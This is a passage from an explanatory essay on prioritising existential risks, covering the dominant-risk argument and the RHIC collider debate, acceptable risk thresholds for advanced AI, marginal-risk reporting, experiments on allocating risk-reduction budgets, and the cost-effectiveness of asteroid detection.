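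Biologists disagree about how likely such successors are. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) studies four steps on the way to humans: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It starts with no assumption about how long each step usually takes, even to the nearest factor of ten, and then uses the dates at which the steps happened on Earth. It concludes that the typical waiting times are probably longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Our own existence doesn't rule this out, because intelligent observers exist only on planets where every step happened in time.

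After human extinction, evolution wouldn't have to repeat all of these steps. If mammals survived, only intelligence would be missing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the time left for complex life at 0.8 to 1.3 billion years, before the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for it. If intelligence arises at a constant rate, with an average wait of β years, the chance that it appears within T years is

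1 − e^(−T/β)

With a billion years left, that chance is 63% if the average wait is a billion years, about 10% if it is ten billion and 1% if it is a hundred billion. We have only one example of human-like intelligence from which to estimate the average wait.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that there may have been no such improbable steps. The long wait might have another cause. For example, if the air contained too little oxygen for large animals until late in the Earth's history, we can infer little from the delay about how improbable intelligence was once such animals existed. On this view, another intelligent species could readily emerge if humans died out, according to Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*.

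The value of a successor is also a moral question. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* points out that how bad an existential catastrophe is depends partly on whether other moral agents exist or will arise, and on what they would do with our part of the universe. A small minority of people would even reverse the ranking of B and C, because on their view a disaster is worse if it spares the animals. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* notes that someone who thinks wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and expects this to continue, might consider the end of all life good. The same person might think it bad if humans alone died out, since perhaps only humans could ever end that suffering.

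### Does surviving one disaster make the next more dangerous?

A survivable disaster could lower the later risk of extinction by prompting people to take precautions, or raise it by leaving them less able to cope. This matters a lot if such disasters are common. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* considers a hypothetical risk of 1–2% a year for catastrophes short of extinction, which would give a 63–87% chance of at least one in a century.

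Suppose that D happens and danger A comes afterwards. Without D, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving A. If D has a 2% chance of ending in permanent collapse, it improves humanity's overall prospects only if the survivors' precautions reduce the risk from A from 20% to below 18.4%. If the chance of permanent collapse is 10%, they have to reduce it to below 11.1%. But if D weakens institutions and so raises the risk from A to 25%, humanity's chance of getting through both falls to 73.5%, even with a 2% chance of permanent collapse, mostly because of the increased risk from A.

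The economic record gives some support to the idea that societies recover. Martin and Pindyck rely on a study of floods, storms and earthquakes in 196 countries, which found a statistically significant effect on national income ten years later only for the deadliest 1% of disasters. After those, income was 28% lower than it would otherwise have been. They also cite evidence that countries regain, on average, about half of the output they lose in economic crises, and that plagues can make later generations better off. After a plague, each survivor has more land and can demand higher wages.

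But countries hit by an earthquake can get help from abroad, and after a global disaster there would be nobody outside to help. Income is also a poor measure of extinction risk. A country could regain its wealth after a war and spend it on more dangerous weapons.

The historical evidence on precautions is mixed. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The response to the Spanish flu looks weaker. A century later, the entire annual budget of the main American public health agency was about $8 billion, although Martin and Pindyck estimate that averting pandemics would be worth around $1 trillion a year to the United States. The estimate is an upper limit on what the country should be willing to pay, and effective precautions might cost far less, but they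 conclude that it should spend much more than it does.

One disaster can also lead to another. The two world wars and the Great Depression account for many of the worst economic losses in the data behind the 2020 model. The model treats disasters as independent, but these were not. The Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, and the Second World War led the United States to build the first nuclear weapons. Humanity survived all three events, but they helped create a danger that could kill far more people. The Second World War also led to the founding of the United Nations, so one event can both raise and lower the risk.

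Precautions usually target the kind of disaster that people have just experienced. A pandemic may lead to better vaccines without doing anything about nuclear war, whereas a breakdown of government makes it harder to respond to every danger, so a disaster severe enough to wreck institutions probably raises later risk on balance. Near misses and limited disasters are more likely to lower it, because they can frighten people into acting while leaving governments able to act.

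## Is a new danger acceptable because larger ones already exist?

Running a new kind of experiment or releasing a new technology is a choice, unlike humanity's exposure to asteroids. If the choice adds a small danger to a world that already faces larger ones, the small one can seem unimportant. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls this reasoning the argument of dominant risk.

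The simplest version of this argument is that a new artificial danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the existing ones. In a stricter version, it must be smaller than the natural dangers that nobody can avoid. Requiring the new danger to be *much* smaller makes either version stricter.

Whether a new danger seems acceptable depends on which dangers it is compared with. In the invented example, danger C has a probability of 0.1%, far below A's 20% and B's 2%, so it passes a comparison with existing dangers. But 0.1% is ten times Ord's estimate for all natural dangers together, so C fails a comparison with those.

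Kent sides with people who find it irrational to accept a new danger because larger ones already exist. He argues that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk wouldn't be excused just because everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years anyway. Asteroids are also a poor example of an unavoidable danger, because people can look for them and may be able to deflect them. Kent accepts that many thoughtful people disagree with him and that the argument deserves a fuller discussion, but he thinks nobody can legitimately use it to justify risking a catastrophe until there is a consensus behind it.

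### The RHIC collider

Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared it might create a negatively charged strangelet, which would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and eventually consume the Earth.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on this risk that didn't depend on the theory of strangelets. The Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays, fast particles from space. But a strangelet created there might move so fast that it broke up before doing harm, while one created at RHIC might be almost at rest. They therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space, some of which would also leave slow strangelets. Newly forming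 stars would sweep up these strangelets and explode. Since only a few stars per galaxy explode in a millennium, fewer than about one in 10^19 such collisions can produce a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would produce 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so Dar and colleagues concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years.

Kent points out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as their limit allows, RHIC would probably destroy the Earth at some point in those 500 million years. Over the planned ten years, the limit is 2 × 10^−8, or one in 50 million. Since six billion people were alive at the time, this allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. De Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's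 population.

People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN also discussed an "asteroid test", which compares a new extinction risk with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth with a probability of about 10^−8 a year. If such an impact has at least a one in ten chance of ending humanity, the extinction risk is between 10^−9 and 10^−8 a year. The upper limit on the risk from RHIC, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10^−9 a year. RHIC therefore passes the test if every such impact would end humanity, and narrowly fails if only one in ten would.

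Kent prefers a comparison with radiation policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste required operators to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. The events that cause such harm would typically kill fewer than ten people. Assuming five deaths, that is 5 × 10^−6 expected deaths a year. To stay within that figure, a danger that would kill six billion people must have a probability below about 10^−15 a year. Counting the 10^17 people who might live in the future lowers the maximum probability to about 10^−22 a year.

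Kent concedes that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit on risk. His limits are also hard to apply, because safety arguments can contain mistakes and no single calculation could show that a risk is as low as 10^−15.

The physicists relied mainly on theory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argue that a disaster would require four unlikely things to be true together:

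- Strange matter is stable in large amounts. Despite vigorous searches, nobody has found any.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous. Theory suggests that surface effects make small lumps unstable.
- The most stable strangelets have a negative charge. Theory strongly favours a positive charge, which would make them harmless.
- The collider can produce them. Theory suggests that such collisions are a poor way to make strangelets, and that RHIC would be even less likely to make them than earlier machines with lower energies.

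Jaffe and colleagues say that the limits from the Moon and the stars aren't central to their case. Anyone can get around those limits by making strange enough assumptions about strangelets, but these assumptions don't make a disaster at RHIC any more likely. According to Kent, their first draft said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", and they removed such remarks after he criticised them.

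Kent doesn't dispute the theoretical arguments. He says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, and his figure of 120 deaths is only the maximum that one limit on the risk allows. Later evidence has supported the physicists. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that measurements at RHIC fit a simple model of how particles form. In that model, strangelets are even less likely to form at the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) than at RHIC.

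Theory can still change. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Frank Wilczek ruled out black holes at the colliders of the time using theoretical assumptions that advances in string theory later undermined. Ellis and colleagues therefore give more than one argument that the LHC is safe. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost immediately, and if they didn't, cosmic rays would also have created them in dense stars, which still exist.

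If the theoretical case is right, the asteroid test is unnecessary. The test matters only to people who doubt the theory, and for them up to 120 expected deaths remain unexplained.

### What the larger dangers change

With A and B present, adding C lowers the chance of survival by 0.078 percentage points, 21.6% less than the 0.1 points it would if it were the only danger. A new danger of 15% would also be smaller than A, and its effect would shrink by the same 21.6%, but it would still lower the chance of survival by 11.8 points, so the shrinkage doesn't come from C being smaller than A. A new danger's effect shrinks by nearly 100% only if the existing dangers make extinction almost certain, or if the new danger strikes only in futures where one of the others does too.

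The argument of dominant risk also sets no limit on how many dangers people may add. If C is acceptable because it is smaller than A, so is the next danger of 0.1%. A hundred independent dangers of that size would lower the chance of survival from 78.4% to 70.9%, even though each one is smaller than A.

The test also becomes easier to pass as the world becomes more dangerous. If A rose from 20% to 40%, the largest new danger the simple version allows would also double. Someone who had just created a large danger could then use it to justify creating another.

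Thorstad's long-run model, when it assumes high constant risk, seems to support the argument. If A and B recur every century, they reduce the expected loss from adding C for this century by more than 99%, because humanity has so little future left to lose.

Everyone alive would still lose about four months of life, or about twenty months if C returns every century once created. An experiment would need large benefits to justify either loss.

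Anyone who defends C in this way has to accept that the risk stays above 20% in every century, because if A and B are dangers only in this century, the discount is only about a fifth. Under the same model, work on A this century can't be worth more than a single century of human life. So nobody can consistently excuse a new danger because humanity's future will be short and also ask for money to prevent another because that future could be enormous.

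Imposing a new danger on people without their consent is also morally objectionable, even if they already face larger ones. A patient with a year to live has less to lose than a healthy person, but a doctor still can't give them a dangerous drug without asking.

### Taking one risk to remove others

Existing dangers *can* justify a new one if the new one reduces them. Suppose a technology carries a one-off 5% risk of extinction but cuts all other risk from 21.7% to 10%. The chance of survival rises from about 78% to

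0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

If the technology did nothing about the other dangers, the chance would fall to 74.4%. Under the argument of dominant risk, the technology would be acceptable in both cases, because its 5% risk is less than A's 20%. But whether the technology is worth its risk depends on how much of the other risk it removes. With this cut, people could accept a one-off risk of up to 13% and still have a better chance than without the technology.

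It is usually possible to delay a new technology instead of rejecting it outright. Suppose developers can halve the technology's own risk every ten years, and the other dangers are spread evenly over the century. Waiting makes the technology safer, but in the meantime humanity faces the other dangers at their full level.

| When people introduce the technology | Its one-off risk | Chance of surviving the century |
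|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 85.5% |
| After 10 years | 2.5% | 86.5% |
| After 20 years | 1.25% | 86.4% |
| After 30 years | 0.6% | 85.8% |
| After 50 years | 0.2% | 83.8% |
| Never | – | 78.3% |

The best time to go ahead is after about 13 years, when the one-off risk is about 2%. Going ahead now is much better than never doing so, but about one percentage point worse than waiting until then. That loss is more than ten times the loss from adding danger C.

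*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a general rule for a superintelligent AI system that would remove all background risk if it worked. People should wait as long as a year's delay improves the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. If the risk of the launch shrinks by a share g each year and the background risk is b a year, they should go ahead when the launch risk has fallen to about

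b / (b + g)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, this is about 1%.

A government that fears for its own survival may accept a much higher launch risk. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of destruction each year, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%. In this model, publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity. If the technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government goes ahead, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is 1%.

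### The case of advanced AI

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a risk of up to 2%, which he calls his "Faust parameter", that continued AI development ends humanity. His reason, according to Häggström (2025) in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. In the invented example, accepting a 2% risk from AI lowers the total risk if AI cuts the other risk from 21.7% to below about 20%.

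Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it seems acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive. The benefit doesn't build up the same way, since AI can remove the other dangers only once.

Häggström also objects that AI companies haven't asked the people whose lives they are risking. He accepts that giving everyone a veto would effectively ban any large project, but thinks the companies need some form of democratic consent. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

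The case for AI as protection is harder to make with Ord's figures than with Aaronson's 2%. If the other dangers in Ord's table are independent, humanity would have a 91.3% chance of surviving the century without AI. Suppose that building advanced AI carries his 10% risk, and that AI removes every other danger if it goes well. The chance of survival is then 90%, so even on this generous assumption, building AI makes survival this century slightly less likely. Over two centuries, it makes survival more likely if the other dangers stay the same, because the chance without AI falls to about 83%. The case for AI as protection therefore depends on how long the other dangers will last, and on whether people can reduce them in some other way.

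McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers whether delaying superintelligent AI would reduce existential risk. He separates state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligent AI. He guesses that such an AI would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, so on their own they give almost no reason to build it sooner.

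Other new technologies matter more. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts their combined risk at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the gain from another year of safety research. McAleese thinks another year of delay might well reduce the total risk, but he wouldn't delay for centuries, because the gains from safety research will eventually shrink.

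Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much more willing to go ahead. He argues that people are choosing between different risky paths, since there is no safe one, and compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could raise that to 1,400 years, launching it now would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

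1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. In Bostrom's models that allow for safety research, the best course is often to develop the AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom's results differ from McAleese's mainly because he counts different deaths. People with 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If we use that as the background risk in the formula above, the acceptable launch risk rises from 1% to about 20%. But most of these deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, because other people live on. Bostrom's calculation is about the interests of people alive today, and he leaves the effect on future generations for later work.

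In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that Bostrom's models reflect what people want, and suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. By contrast, *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that people who care about the distant future should also count the enormous benefits it would lose without advanced AI.

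### Official limits

Regulators sometimes define a tolerable risk by comparison with existing ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes a proposal for nuclear power by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. His upper limit was the risk that people accept in everyday life, about 1 death per 10,000 people per year. His much stricter design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a similar goal in 1986, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant.

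Such rules are a strict form of the argument of dominant risk. They are easier to defend for power plants, where an accident leaves a country able to change its rules, than for extinction. We can see the problem by applying them to extinction anyway:

| Rule for a new danger | Highest risk per century | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than Ord's total risk | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
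| A thousandth of Ord's total risk | 1 in 6,000 | 1.3 million |
| A thousandth of Ord's natural risk | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Kent's limit from radiation policy | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |

Limiting a new danger to 0.1% of an existing risk could allow over a million expected deaths or fewer than a thousand, depending on which risk people choose for comparison.

Many official limits are fixed numbers instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US aviation standard of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. UK nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. But European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. This rule works well when a new train replaces an old one, because the total risk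 doesn't rise. It doesn't justify adding a new danger while all the old ones remain.

AI companies increasingly make this kind of comparison using "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be a world without modern AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk sensible in general, but examines rules that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. These rules have some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk, just as C adds nothing if it strikes only where A does.

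Judging a new danger against existing ones lets the baseline rise as dangers are added. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about a shift from comparing new models with a world before modern AI to comparing them with the most dangerous models already available. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth could be 6.7 times as risky as the starting point, although no single step looks large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

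*Marginal risk is BS* argues that because there are three to ten leading AI developers, the risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that if three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and it falls by only 3.2 points if one of them stops. The arithmetic is correct, but all three developers could use it to excuse themselves, even though the whole risk would disappear if they all stopped. This gives them a reason to agree on a common limit.

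The same commenter thinks developers actually justify their work by saying that it improves the odds of a good future. Arguing that one risk reduces others can be sound, but it requires evidence that the odds improve.

AI companies have moved towards making their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger limits, with some citing competitors' actions. A fixed limit on risk would prevent commitments from weakening in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for not stating how much risk it will tolerate, and recommends that it set a maximum for each type of danger, ideally in terms of probability and severity.

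Someone also has to set the maximum acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave that decision to others. Kent similarly wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. He illustrates what can happen otherwise with the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would have cancelled the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind the figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made it up.

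## How do people and institutions divide effort between rare and common dangers?

A formula can show the best way to divide a budget between several dangers, but people mostly rely on judgement. Psychologists have tested that judgement by giving people all the relevant numbers and comparing their choices with the best possible ones.

Elga and colleagues, whose formula ranks dangers by survival probability divided by addressability, gave the problem to 2,072 Americans. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to prevent human extinction, and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers. They saw how likely each danger was and how much the whole budget would reduce it. The numbers varied across 120 problems.

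To see what a good answer looks like, suppose that in a similar problem, spending all $100 million on any one danger would raise the chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points.

| Danger | Chance of surviving it at first | Best division | Even division |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $83 million | $33 million |
| Second | 30% | $17 million | $33 million |
| Third | 60% | nothing | $33 million |
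| All three | 1.8% | raises it to 7.4% | raises it to 5.6% |

Participants' answers were too close to the even division. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one danger gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, about the same as a split of 68%, 22% and 10%. The participants' had 1.03, about the same as a split of 51%, 25% and 24%. Averaging across participants may account for some of the difference. If half of them gave everything to one danger and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though nobody chose that.

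Averaging can't so easily explain the other main result, that participants paid too little attention to low survival chances. Elga and colleagues fitted the same simple model to the participants' answers and to the best answers. Participants responded to addressability about 80% as strongly as they should have, but to survival chances only about a quarter as strongly. They weren't just adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them, or they would have given all the money to the most addressable danger.

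Presenting the problem differently didn't help. The first group had read how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster. A second group read how much it would raise the chance of avoiding each one. A third group also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply that chance. In the invented problem, those numbers would be 4, 2 and 1.5, which makes the first danger the clear choice. But average answers matched the best answers less closely in both new groups, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.74 in the first group. The multipliers also seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

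Elga and colleagues recommend that decision-makers compare whole plans instead of separate projects, with each plan labelled with how much it reduces the overall risk. In the invented problem, decision-makers would choose between a plan that gives humanity a 7.4% chance of surviving and one that gives it a 5.6% chance. The experiments didn't test this recommendation, though it sounds sensible.

### Too little or too much for the worst danger?

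*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which players faced dangers one at a time. They earned money over 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which would wipe out their bonus and stop them from earning more. Every £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round. If the three levels of risk were equally common, a player who spent nothing would have had about a 0.2% chance of surviving all 100 rounds.

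The same £0.02 removes five percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 points from a 2.5% risk. Suppose extinction would cost a player £3 in past and future earnings. Another halving is then worth buying as long as the risk is above about 1.3%:

| Risk in the round | Halvings worth buying | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | £0.02 | 1.25% |
| 5% | 2 | £0.04 | 1.25% |
| 10% | 3 | £0.06 | 1.25% |

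The best strategy was to spend more on large risks until all the risks were about equally small, but players spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than they would have with that strategy. Players never had to divide a fixed sum between dangers, so the tendency to treat unequal risks too equally isn't limited to splitting a budget.

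In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) found what looks like the opposite mistake. They studied projects that succeed only if two independent requirements are both met. If the chances of meeting them are 20% and 40%, the project has an 8% chance of success. Raising the lower chance by 15 points or the higher one by 30 points improves this to 14%, so people should be indifferent, but they tend to prefer raising the lower chance. The researchers call this the worst-first heuristic, meaning that people judge an improvement by what it does to the biggest obstacle.

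In one experiment, participants had to meet two requirements to win a bonus, and could improve their chance of meeting one of them by typing the letters "ab" many times. They agreed to do so 59% of the time when it helped with the less likely requirement and 49% of the time when it helped with the more likely one, although the effect on their overall chance of winning was the same. In another experiment, participants were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to make the effort for the more likely requirement, even though it did more good there. The pattern was strongest in a small group of 67 managers, who read about a company that needed both sensors and software for a self-driving car. Given two improvements of equal value, 87% chose the one for the component less likely to be ready.

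The two sets of findings are hard to combine into one rule. Elga and colleagues found that people give too little weight to a low chance of survival, while Lewis and colleagues found that they give too much. The different tasks probably explain this. Someone choosing a single improvement can't spread their effort, but someone dividing $100 million can, and equal shares are an easy starting point. A person may well see the worst danger as the most urgent and give it the largest share, but still give it less than the formula recommends.

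Lewis and colleagues excluded many participants for rushing or misunderstanding the instructions. In several experiments, these participants slightly favoured whichever improvement was larger in percentage points, perhaps because they simply looked for the biggest number. Careful people, by contrast, may favour reducing the worst danger too strongly.

The worst-first experiments also provide some evidence on Elga and colleagues' advice. Showing people the overall chance of success didn't remove the bias when they considered one improvement at a time. But the bias didn't appear when they chose between two complete lotteries instead of deciding which part of one lottery to improve. These results support comparing whole plans side by side, and suggest that adding the overall risk to each project's description isn't enough.

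People sometimes handle extinction risks well. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, asked 157 people to choose 100 times between a safe bet that paid at most 1p and a risky one that paid up to 10p but had a 5% chance of ending their earnings. In one version, extinction also wiped out everything they had won so far, and their choices were very close to the best strategy. In the other version, they kept their winnings, so the best strategy was to play safe for the first 56 rounds and take the risky bet in every round after that. Their choices moved in the right direction but were far from this strategy. The task has only one danger, so it shows that people can respond to what they stand to lose, but not that they can choose well between dangers.

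### From the laboratory to policy

Most of these tasks use risks far higher than those many people assign to real dangers. As Elga has accepted, survival chances make only a modest difference when every danger is below about 10%, so ignoring them is then a much less serious mistake.

Dividing money too evenly can still make it much less effective when the risks are small. If a dollar removes three times as many points from one danger as from another, and returns are constant, an even split removes only two thirds as much risk as the best plan. In practice, though, returns usually diminish, so a more even division is often right. Participants may have applied a habit that works well in ordinary life to a problem designed to make that habit fail.

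The participants were also mostly members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want someone to repeat the work with policymakers. Unlike the participants, governments have analysts and don't have to decide in a few minutes.

The biggest difference between experiments and real decisions may be that real decision-makers don't know the probabilities. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* describes a survey in which over 30% of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. Ord's estimate for the next century is 1 in 6, though it also covers catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Someone who starts from the lower figure will spend almost nothing on any of the dangers, however well they divide the money. Experiments that supply the probabilities can't show errors in people's own estimates, so they are better evidence about how people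 use estimates than about why societies spend what they do.

### How funders choose

Some funders and advisers try to replace intuition with explicit criteria. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. These criteria fit together if we define them suitably:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

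Scale is the good done by solving one more per cent of the problem. Solvability is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per dollar. 80,000 Hours once scored solvability by a general impression, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

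Under the formula, if two dangers would be equally bad and one is a thousand times less likely, its scale is a thousand times smaller. It can still be the better use of money if it is a thousand times more neglected, or 50 times more neglected and 20 times more solvable. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* explains that people can score the factors on a logarithmic scale and add the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Adding ordinary scores out of five would be a mistake, because being a million times less likely could then lower a danger's score by at most four points.

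How neglected a problem looks depends on which spending we count. 80,000 Hours says that work to prevent engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, a five-hundredth of what climate change gets. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd compares about $1 billion of charitable money for preventing pandemics with $6–10 billion for climate change, which is only six to ten times as much. He also compares all spending on the worst pandemics, probably under $10 billion, with $1.6 trillion of climate finance, a ratio of at least 160. Much of that $1.6 trillion presumably pays for things people would want anyway, such as power stations, so the total may overstate how much effort goes into climate change.

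Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a similar method. The organization (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) directs donations for several wealthy donors and looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. It points out that cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money, or over 12 times as much per death. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the next dollar would do more good against tuberculosis.

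Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because tractability is hard to judge in advance and problems that look hopeless can become solvable a few years later. In an early review of global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy had already tentatively concluded that the importance of these risks and the lack of other funders outweighed their low tractability.

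A funder that pays less attention to tractability tends to favour common dangers. The importance of a danger depends partly on its probability, so a rare danger scores badly on importance, and an unusually cheap and reliable solution is one of the few things that can make up for that. Such a funder is more likely to overlook these solutions, but it also avoids spending money on minor problems just because they are easy to solve.

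Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar does about as much good in every programme. The letter also says this approach is limited, because many of the best grants didn't exist until staff had found a founder or helped set up an organisation, and comparing existing proposals would have missed them. A neglected rare danger is likely to have this problem, because there may be nobody to fund.

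### How governments choose

Many governments start from a list of hazards. The British government's National Risk Register plots each hazard on a grid by likelihood and impact. Recent editions describe a "reasonable worst case" for each hazard and assign it one of five levels of likelihood, usually measured over five years. The lowest level covers likelihoods below 0.2% and the highest covers those above 25%.

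Such a grid works well for floods and power cuts, but it is hardly any use for telling existential dangers apart. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.17% in five years, which belongs in the lowest level. His 1 in a million for asteroids belongs there too, although it is more than 30,000 times smaller. The impact scale has the same weakness, because its top level starts at about a thousand deaths in Britain, so a severe flood and human extinction could both count as "catastrophic".

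A register of this kind is reasonable for emergency planning, its intended use, because hospitals and fire services need to know which events to prepare for in the next few years. It becomes a problem if officials also use the grid to decide how much to spend on prevention, because the grid doesn't show how far each hazard could be reduced, or at what cost.

Cost-benefit analysis takes cost into account because it ranks projects instead of hazards. Analysts estimate how many deaths and how much damage a project would prevent, convert these into money, and compare the result with the project's cost. A project to reduce a rare danger can rank well if it is cheap. But the usual method counts the deaths of people alive now or soon, and gives little or no value to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. It also usually assesses each project separately. Martin and Pindyck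 showed that this can mislead when several large dangers exist together.

### The search for asteroids

Asteroid detection is a good test of these methods because the danger is rare and the results are unusually easy to measure. In 1998 NASA, the American space agency, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It passed that mark a few years late, at a cost of roughly $70 million. According to Ord's book *The Precipice*, the search had this effect on the estimated chance of an impact:

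| Width of the asteroid | Share found | Chance of impact in an average century | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km | about 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 10 km | over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | below 1 in 150 million |

The estimates in the last column are lower because astronomers calculated the orbits of the asteroids they found, and none will hit the Earth in the next century. Only the few undiscovered asteroids still pose a risk. The estimates are for the chance of an impact, not of extinction, and they leave out comets, which Ord's overall figure of 1 in a million includes.

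Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, describes the search as improving our estimate of the risk. The search didn't move any asteroids, so in one sense it made nobody safer. Its practical value came from the chance of finding an asteroid on course for the Earth early enough for people to deflect it. Before the search began, that chance was about 1 in 6,000.

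The $70 million asteroid search was probably a good use of money, even without counting any benefit to future generations. Suppose an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide would kill a quarter of humanity, and that people could deflect any such asteroid they found in time. The search then saved over 300,000 lives in expectation, at about $220 each. Deflection adds little to the cost, because a $10 billion mission with a 1 in 6,000 chance of being needed has an expected cost of under $2 million. Todd puts the cost of saving a child's life through a very effective health charity at about $3,000. The search would match that even if an impact killed only about 2% of humanity.

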